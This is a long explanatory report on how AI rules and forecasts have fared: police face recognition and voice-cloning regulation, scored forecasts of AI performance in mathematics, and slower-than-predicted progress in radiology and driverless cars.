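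In January 2020 the *New York Times* revealed that Clearview AI, a small American company, had copied more than three billion photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites without asking the people in them. The resulting database was much larger than those of most police forces. Customers could upload a picture of a stranger and get back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from. By the company's count, more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using the service within the previous year.

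The European Union's AI Act has prohibited the untargeted scraping of photographs for face recognition databases since 2 February 2025, five years after the Clearview disclosure. Since the same date, it has also prohibited police from using live face recognition in public places, except to look for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. For these uses, police need a national law that permits them and, except in emergencies, advance approval from a court or an independent authority. The prohibition does not cover searches of recorded pictures, like the one that led police to Williams, which the Act regulates separately.

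### Police use in 2025 and 2026

Britain has gone much further with live face recognition, in which cameras compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. By June 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales had used it, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*. London's Metropolitan Police attributed 962 arrests to it in the year to September 2025. It can also yield few arrests. Hampshire's force scanned 406,001 faces in a year and recorded 26 arrests, about one for every 15,600 faces.

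Mistakes have continued, including in searches of stored photographs. In January 2026 police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton, after a search wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes. They held him for nearly ten hours, and one of the police forces involved later acknowledged that bias in the software may have led to the arrest.

Britain still has no statute specifically on police face recognition. The High Court decided in April 2026 that the Metropolitan Police's own policy set sufficient legal limits. In November the government nevertheless promised a dedicated law, independent testing for bias, and a watchdog that could seek an injunction against a force that broke the rules. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the existing requirements as a "vast patchwork system" and mentions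 £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

London police first tried live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, so ministers had ten years to collect evidence. They still keep no central record of the arrests or convictions that result from the technology, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

In the United States, federal immigration agents use face recognition on the street through a phone app called Mobile Fortify. Illinois and Chicago allege in a lawsuit that agents have used it more than 100,000 times since about June 2025, sometimes on children who are US citizens, according to Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*.

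### How software copies a voice

Older speech synthesis needed hours of recordings of one person and could produce only that person's voice. Newer systems learn from thousands of speakers how voices differ in pitch, tone, accent and rhythm. In a common design, one network reduces a new recording to a list of numbers that describes the voice, much as face recognition software does with a face. A second network uses those numbers to read out any text in that voice. A few seconds of speech are enough because the system is already trained to produce speech and needs the sample only for the characteristics of the new voice.

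In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a system trained on 60,000 hours of English speech that could imitate a person's voice from a three-second sample. It treats the sample as the start of a recording and continues it in the same voice, with new words. By the end of that year, companies were selling voice cloning to the public.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a recorded call that sounded like President Biden and urged them to stay at home. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had commissioned the call.

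The FCC's chairwoman proposed a response about a week later. The commissioners adopted the FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) on 2 February and released it on 8 February, with immediate effect. The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 already restricted calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. Congress wrote it with recorded sales messages in mind, but its wording also covered cloned voices, so the FCC only had to confirm that the Act applied to them.

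The commission had also done some of the work beforehand by opening an inquiry into AI and robocalls in November 2023, according to Akin Gump's *FCC Ruling on AI-Generated Robocalls Reflects Focus on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Twenty-six state attorneys general had sent comments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024).

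The ruling allows AI-generated voices in robocalls on the same terms as other recorded calls, which generally require the recipient's consent, as the law firm Wiley explained in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024). It is therefore narrower than the FCC's announcement that it had made such voices "illegal". Fraudsters are unlikely to ask for consent. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 under a separate law against faking the number a call comes from. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

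| | Police face recognition | Cloned voices in phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2014 to 2018: failed searches fall from 4% to 0.2% | January 2023: a three-second sample is enough |
| Prominent harm | January 2020: arrest of Robert Williams | 21 January 2024: fake Biden call |
| Rule | June 2024: Detroit settlement; February 2025: EU prohibitions | 8 February 2024: FCC ruling |
| Time from harm to rule | About 4 years 5 months; about 5 years | 18 days |

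The delay in the last row depends on which harm one counts from. In 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had imitated an executive's voice to trick a British energy company into sending them €220,000. The FCC's ruling came nearly five years after that theft.

### AI-made intimate images

In late 2017, a Reddit user posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of famous actresses. Many laws against sharing private sexual pictures did not clearly cover fabricated ones. Virginia extended its law to such fakes in 2019, and other states followed.

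Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025. The Act criminalises publishing intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and had until May 2026 to set up a process for this. The European Union amended its AI Act to ban AI-made intimate images of people who have not consented, and AI-made child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about nine years after the Reddit videos.

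### Why one rule took weeks and another took years

The FCC acted quickly largely because it already had the 1991 statute. The slow progress on faked intimate images supports this explanation. Few people defended the images and no public service relied on them, but a federal law still took more than seven years because Congress had to write a new offence.

Since 2008, Illinois has required companies to get people's consent before collecting their face data. The ACLU sued Clearview under that law in May 2020, and two years later the company agreed to stop offering its database to most private businesses in the United States. The EU's specific prohibition on scraping came almost three years after that agreement.

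But an existing law that covers the harm is not always enough. The US Constitution already required probable cause for an arrest, yet Williams still had to sue and then wait three years for a settlement. The FCC, by contrast, could interpret its statute without a trial or a vote in Congress.

Another possible explanation is that police and vendors had come to depend on face recognition before its harms were well known, which is Collingridge's power problem. No group with comparable influence needed to make robocalls using voices cloned without consent. Britain fits this explanation because its ministers cite arrests, pay for more face recognition vans and plan a law that assumes the police will keep using the technology. San Francisco also fits because it banned a tool that its police said they did not use.

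Detroit fits less well. Its police had used face recognition since 2017 and ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023. They ran 28 in 2024, the year of the settlement, and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). Only one of those nine produced a lead. The 91% drop in searches from 2023 to 2025 suggests that the force did not badly need the software.

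Police dependence on face recognition therefore seems to explain what the slow rules contain better than why they took so long. Detroit, Britain and the European Union all left police a way to keep using the technology. The cities that banned it outright could do so with little disruption if their police did not yet rely on it.

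## Mathematics: forecasts that were written down and scored

A government that wants rules in place before the first wrongful arrest or fraudulent phone call has to rely on forecasts. The accuracy of forecasts about AI capabilities is unusually well documented in mathematics, because problems with definite answers are easy to mark and several groups since 2021 have put probabilities on how well AI systems would do. Most of these groups underestimated the systems, by widely varying margins. One group also made forecasts outside mathematics and overestimated performance on one of those benchmarks.

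### Go and the 2016 survey

The precedent was the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves on a typical turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program can't look far ahead by trying every sequence of moves. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who had written one of the strongest Go programs, guessed that a machine might beat a top player without a handicap in about ten years. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind laboratory, did it in about two, beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016.

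AlphaGo combined a search through possible moves with convolutional networks like those that had won the ImageNet contest. One network picked out promising moves, so the program could skip most of the 250 options, and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and then from millions of games against itself. Coulom's guess was sensible for the programs he knew, which evaluated a position by playing it out to the end many times, largely at random. But he gave no probabilities, so nobody can score his guess.

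A few months later, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and her colleagues collected expectations more systematically. They asked researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, and 352 replied. As a group, the respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2061 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. But the forecast depended greatly on the wording. When Grace's team asked when machines could take over every occupation, which is nearly the same question, the date given a 50% chance was more than 70 years later.

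The respondents expected AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in about 2050, and to find and prove theorems worthy of the top journals in about 2060. Grace's team also asked about a harder Go task than the one AlphaGo had just completed, in which the program could train on only as many games as a human champion plays in a lifetime. The respondents expected success in about 17 years.

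The newsletter Planned Obsolescence judged the 2016 answers reasonably well calibrated. Games and robotics advanced more slowly than the researchers expected, while language, including programming, advanced more quickly. The answers were less accurate when AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022. Respondents thought it would be years before an AI system could write an essay for a high-school history class, but ChatGPT could do so within months. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than respondents had expected the year before.

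### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at the University of California, Berkeley, started a contest on Hypermind, a platform where people earn money by forecasting accurately. Contestants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with larger payouts for the later years.

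The contestants had to submit full probability distributions. Platforms of this kind typically pay by a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is one such rule, someone who thinks an event is 30% likely expects a score of 0.21 if she reports 30%, and a worse score of 0.25 if she reports 10% to sound decisive.

Two of the benchmarks tested large language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. MATH has problems from contests for strong American high-school students, and the system must produce the answer itself. Computer science students who tried it scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects. Guessing earns about 25%, and specialists would score about 90%.

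| Benchmark | What the system has to do | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome | Position in the forecast distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Solve contest problems | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far above the interval |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions | 57.1% | 68% | Far above the interval |
| Something Something v2 | Recognise actions in short videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher | Towards the upper end |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classify small pictures altered to fool it | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Towards the lower end |

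The best score on MATH in 2021 was 6.9%, and the contestants thought a score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. They expected systems to pass 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected it that soon. Google published a score of 50.3% on 30 June 2022, the contest's cutoff date for that year. If Google had published a day later, the contest would have recorded a much smaller forecasting error for 2022.

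Google's Minerva was a language model with extra training on mathematical web pages and scientific papers. It wrote out its working step by step. Google had it attempt each problem many times and took the most common answer, which raised its score from 33.6% to 50.3% without a bigger model.

The forecast was too high on the fourth benchmark, which measures robustness. This benchmark uses pictures from CIFAR-10, the collection that Karpathy labelled in 2011, slightly altered to make a network fail. Progress on robustness was therefore slower than expected in the same year that progress on mathematics was much faster than expected.

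Steinhardt considered whether he had hired poor forecasters. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but is a poor explanation for the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record and a particular interest in AI, which worked without that limit. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% even in 2026. AI researchers would probably have done no better. When Steinhardt's group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond any existing system.

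In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were much better calibrated. The best MATH score was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the best MMLU score was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. Both were well within the range he expected, although two outcomes can't establish much. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two published methods would already give about 74%.

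He had listed ways that scores might rise, such as larger models, more training on mathematical text and better step-by-step working, and estimated the gain from each. He forgot that larger models would also train on more general text. His success on MATH also depended partly on the rules, which barred calculators. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs had reached 84.3%.

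### The persuasion tournament and the Olympiad

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants and compared AI experts with superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of forecasting and debate, in which the organisers rewarded both accuracy and arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

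Participants forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024. Many entered their first answers in July 2022, just after Google published Minerva's result. The superforecasters' initial distribution nevertheless put only a 5% chance on a MATH score above 55% in 2024, even though 55% was less than five points above Minerva's score. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to what happened in AI. QuALITY, the third benchmark in the table, tests reading comprehension on long passages.

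| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for high-school students and has six problems. Shortly before the 2025 event, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no AI system had yet earned the equivalent of a gold medal. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind then did so, each solving five of the six problems. OpenAI's system gave no answer to the sixth. Two of its developers described this to Scientific American as progress, because earlier systems tended to make up an answer.

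The superforecasters' 2.3% forecast gives a Brier score of 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% gives 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible score. All four misses in the table reflect the rapid improvement of language models. Anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to get all four wrong, so the misses do not count as four separate failures.

People who kept revising their forecasts came closer. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) had stricter requirements than the tournament, because the system had to be publicly available. Even so, the crowd's median date by early 2025 was April 2026.

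The tournament's other questions suggest that the participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They were far too optimistic about green energy. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, experts expected $3.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat the two simple rules of assuming no change and extending the current trend.

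The institute found no meaningful correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. The forecasters who were most accurate about 2024 disagreed about the risk by 2100, so a legislator could not settle how dangerous AI will be by asking them.

### From exam problems to open problems

Forecasters have sometimes correctly predicted how well AI would do at very hard mathematics. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of extremely difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. In the survey described in the first section, the median forecast for the best score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and Epoch AI recorded 40.7%. The best score was 2% when the survey opened, but OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24% soon afterwards.

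Progress on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, was much faster. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier with 50 problems in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the later one comes from a corrected set of 43 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) was part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems.

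Unlike benchmark problems, which have known answers, research mathematics deals with questions that nobody has settled. The most famous are the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about them in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI specialists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve one of the problems, or substantially help to, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

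The panellists disagreed widely. A quarter of the experts gave at least even odds for 2030, and many of the high forecasters cited DeepMind's claim that it was close to solving the problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Low forecasters replied that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. They also thought Olympiad problems, which gifted teenagers can solve in an afternoon with known techniques, were a poor guide to problems that can take a whole career. Several mentioned that AI systems were solving less than 10% of Tier 4 problems.

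On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI says in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that its system proved this can happen. About 10,000 copies of an AI model worked on the proof for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

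LEAP's forecast is still hard to score. At the time of the announcement, no independent mathematicians had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. The prize rules also require at least two years between publication and an award, so no award is possible before late 2028. Some panellists had given low probabilities for 2027 partly for this reason, and they could be right about the prize even if the proof is correct.

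### The papers of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in computer science about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*.

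Mathematicians had reason to be careful. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems associated with Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions that the keeper of the problem list had missed.

A Lean proof rules out errors in the reasoning, and about 42% of the main results in the October release had one, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). People still have to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians care about, and that the result matters. Human readers have to check the reasoning in the rest. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one invalidated all three, and it revised 14 others. OpenAI says it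 found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error.

Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. He considered seven relevant, and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the papers to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors. He wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, since outsiders can't judge a success rate from successes alone. He is also sceptical of OpenAI's statement that one AI agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*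 reports that he would treat such claims as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results.

Even if reviewers reject many of the papers, the 2016 respondents' date of about 2060 for research mathematics looks much too late. Their milestone also required the system to choose which theorems to prove. The questions are so specific that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, but OpenAI did not answer a journalist who asked about this.

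### The expert panel and dates for general AI

LEAP's panellists underestimated progress on at least one benchmark outside mathematics. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the best system would score 14% in 2026 on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. However, the test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% meant solving five.

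The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon may also prove too low. A time horizon is the length of task a system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A survey that opened on 20 April 2026 put the record for software tasks at an 80% success rate at 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was about 18 minutes short of the median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

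Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do roughly everything people can do with their minds, have not moved earlier with every result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert in the same survey gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that AGI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, a system must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

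At the end of 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus's best-known question about general AI was that the first such system would arrive in about 2031. By July 2026, the median had moved to October 2032. The expected wait was still about six years, although a year and a half had passed and scores in mathematics had risen enormously. One likely reason is that the system must not only answer questions but also assemble a complicated model car from its parts, and progress on FrontierMath is little evidence of that ability.

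### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasters in 2021 knew the MATH scores of only a couple of language models, all of them low, and the paper that introduced the benchmark reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew. Extrapolating from so few points gives a forecast of slow progress, but that forecast should have a wide interval. Forecasters could have seen from earlier benchmarks that scores sometimes rise quickly. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Mechanically extending trends beat most individuals in the persuasion tournament, but MATH had too few scores to establish much of a trend.

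New methods explain more of the forecasting error. The MATH paper had said that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models, and Minerva then made several improvements at once through extra training, step-by-step working and voting. AlphaGo had exceeded forecasts for Go in much the same way. Forecasters did better when the important method was already public. Steinhardt made his accurate forecasts after Minerva, and those who closely predicted the 2025 FrontierMath score could see what o3 had done. This explanation is incomplete, because some abilities also appear abruptly as models grow, and the superforecasters' first answers on MATH were too low even though Minerva was already public.

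A third possibility is that the record exaggerates how often people are surprised. Researchers design benchmarks that current systems fail but future ones might pass, and companies then work to raise the scores. Forecasting contests use those benchmarks, so their questions tend to cover the parts of AI that are about to improve. An earlier review of Metaculus's AI questions found weak evidence that the crowd expected more progress than occurred. Forecasts for driverless cars were also far too optimistic.

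Selection can explain why surprises are common in these contests, but it doesn't make a miss like the one on MATH any smaller. The contestants knew which benchmark they were forecasting and could have allowed for the attention it would get. The robustness result may be more awkward for regulators. A legislator who relied on the 2021 forecasts would have expected systems to be worse at mathematics and harder to fool than they turned out to be.

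## Driverless cars and radiology: progress slower than forecast

Forecasters mostly underestimated how well AI systems would do at mathematics, but well-informed people overestimated how well they would read medical scans and drive cars. Both jobs depend on recognising what is in a picture, which convolutional networks rapidly got better at after 2012. Within a few years, prominent researchers and companies expected software to take over both jobs by about 2021. Radiologists are still in short supply, and driverless taxis became common in some American cities several years later than their makers had announced.

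### Hinton's forecast for radiology

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other medical scans. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three developers, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten. Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the room, recalls that neither of the other AI researchers on stage, one of whom was Yoshua Bengio, objected.

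Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Taken narrowly, the prediction was about accuracy, and some evidence for it came quickly. CheXNet, a program released in 2017, detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. The advice also depended on the assumptions that reading images was most of the job and that hospitals would let software do it alone.

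The doctor who wrote The New Republic's article knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

### Radiologists since 2016

The number of radiologists enrolled to treat patients under Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). Much of the increase only kept up with population growth. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* gives 11.1 practising radiologists per 100,000 people in 2010 and 11.5 in 2022. Hospitals offered 33% more radiology training posts in 2025 than in 2010.

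Radiologists' average pay rose 6.6% in a year to $609,684 in 2025, according to a survey reported in AuntMinnie's *Interventional radiology tops compensation growth in 2025*. Works in Progress gives a lower figure of $520,000, which is 48% more than in 2015.

Radiology Business' *Imaging volumes continue rising, but not all radiologists shouldering the same burden* describes a study of 46 million scans and similar examinations at about 170 American sites. Imaging volume also grew, by roughly 31% between 2018 and early 2024, but the average number each radiologist read per day barely changed, from 49.1 to 49.4. If software had been doing much of the reading, that average should have risen sharply. The time patients waited between an outpatient scan and its interpretation rose by 177% from 2014 to 2024 in Medicare data, according to Imaging Technology News (2026).

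Hospitals had many AI products to choose from. By the end of 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,430 AI medical devices, 1,094 of them for radiology. These counts come from GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), a press release from a software company whose founder led the research. The FDA's full list had grown to 1,614 entries by September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026).

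FDA authorisation is weak evidence that a device helps patients. Under the usual procedure, a maker only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that researchers looked for studies of 1,357 authorised AI devices and found evaluations of outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions for only three.

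### A Swedish trial of breast screening

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI-assisted reading much more thoroughly. In the Swedish screening programme, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (breast X-ray). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score, which determined whether one radiologist or two read it. The software also marked suspicious areas.

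The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI procedure if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher than the standard one. The top of the interval is 18% higher, so the AI procedure met that criterion.

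Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* described the result as "fewer missed cancer cases". There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The evidence for two other benefits is stronger. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not increase false alarms. It also reduced radiologists' reading by 44%.

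At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial fits Hinton's later view better than his original one. The Decoder reports that he told the *New York Times* he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, and that AI was making radiologists more efficient and more accurate instead of replacing them.

### Company forecasts for driverless cars

Car companies were just as confident, and their deadlines were easier to check.

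| Company and date of forecast | Forecast | On the road at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Large numbers of cars without steering wheels or pedals, in ride services by 2021 | No such cars; Ford's partner Argo AI ran test cars with safety drivers |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A large-scale driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019 | No public service; its subsidiary Cruise was testing cars with safety drivers |
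| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million driverless taxis in 2020 | No driverless taxis; some customers were trying software that a driver had to supervise |

These statements aren't comparable to the scored forecasts of mathematics. The companies gave no probabilities, and they had investors and customers to impress. Hinton had less to gain from exaggerating, so his mistake is better evidence of what experts believed.

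Driverless taxis did eventually reach the public. In October 2020 Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, opened a public service with nobody at the wheel in the suburbs of Phoenix. By 2 September 2026 it was operating in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to state data compiled by the website Robotaxi Tracker (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Waymo now drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, which is expensive.

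The best-known crash figures come from Waymo itself. Its researchers compared the crash rate over 56.7 million miles its cars had driven without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They found that Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. Such crashes are rare, so the exact percentage is uncertain. The figure also applies to the streets and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate.

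### Why test scores ran ahead of use

Tests mostly contain ordinary cases, but hospitals and roads also produce unusual ones. The makers of radiology software usually train it on clear images with an agreed diagnosis and leave out blurred or awkwardly angled ones. Of the products in 2024 whose makers reported the number of test sites, 38% had been tested at only one hospital. Works in Progress reports that accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from other hospitals, which may use slightly different equipment. One radiologist described a program that labelled surgical staples as bleeding because they make bright streaks in the image.

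Small error rates also add up over a long task. Suppose a journey has 100 steps, such as junctions and lane changes, and a car handles each one correctly 99% of the time. If errors are independent and the car can't recover from them, its chance of completing the journey without a mistake is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. To complete 99% of journeys without a mistake, the car needs to handle about 99.99% of steps correctly. Improving from 99% to 99.99% adds less than one percentage point to a test score, but it may determine whether the car needs a driver.

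Proving such reliability takes a long time. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation estimated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. If *r* is the average number of deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in *n* miles is roughly e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death.

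The way people use a tool can also cancel out its benefits. The FDA approved an older kind of software for finding breast cancer in 1998, after it did well in trials. By 2010, doctors used it on about 74% of American mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. One explanation is that doctors relied on it too much. In a 2004 experiment, specialists who used such software found barely half of the cancers, while a group without it found 68%. Many seemed to assume that an image showed no cancer if the software gave no warning.

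Someone must also pay when a machine makes a mistake. Many American malpractice policies now cover a diagnosis only if a doctor has reviewed it, because one faulty program could harm thousands of patients. IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few that the FDA allows to work without a doctor. Its maker promises to compensate clinics for errors if they follow the instructions, which exclude children and require good-quality photographs. Driverless taxi companies face a similar problem because they have no driver to hold responsible.

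Finally, the tests left out much of a radiologist's job. Works in Progress cites a 2012 study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, advised other doctors and taught. The figure probably understates how exposed a typical radiologist is to automation because, as a reader pointed out, the study counted meals as part of the working day. But faster reading doesn't necessarily mean fewer radiologists. After American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, doctors ordered more scans, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

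### California's permits and the Cruise crash

California passed a law on driverless cars in 2012, long before anyone could ride in one as a customer. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then created three permits:

1. Testing with a trained safety driver, available since 2014. The company needs $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee, and must report collisions.
2. Testing without a driver, available since 2018. The company must also monitor its cars remotely and tell the police how to deal with them.
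3. Deployment, which allows the company to offer its cars to the public.

A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which has its own permit stages and decides when the company may charge fares. Both agencies can limit a permit to certain places, hours, speeds and weather.

In October 2020, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Cruise a permit to test cars without a driver. In June 2022, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco, at night and at no more than 30 miles per hour. In August 2023, the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo offer paid rides throughout the city at any hour. City officials had objected that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire engines. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine,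 and the Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its fleet during the department's investigation.

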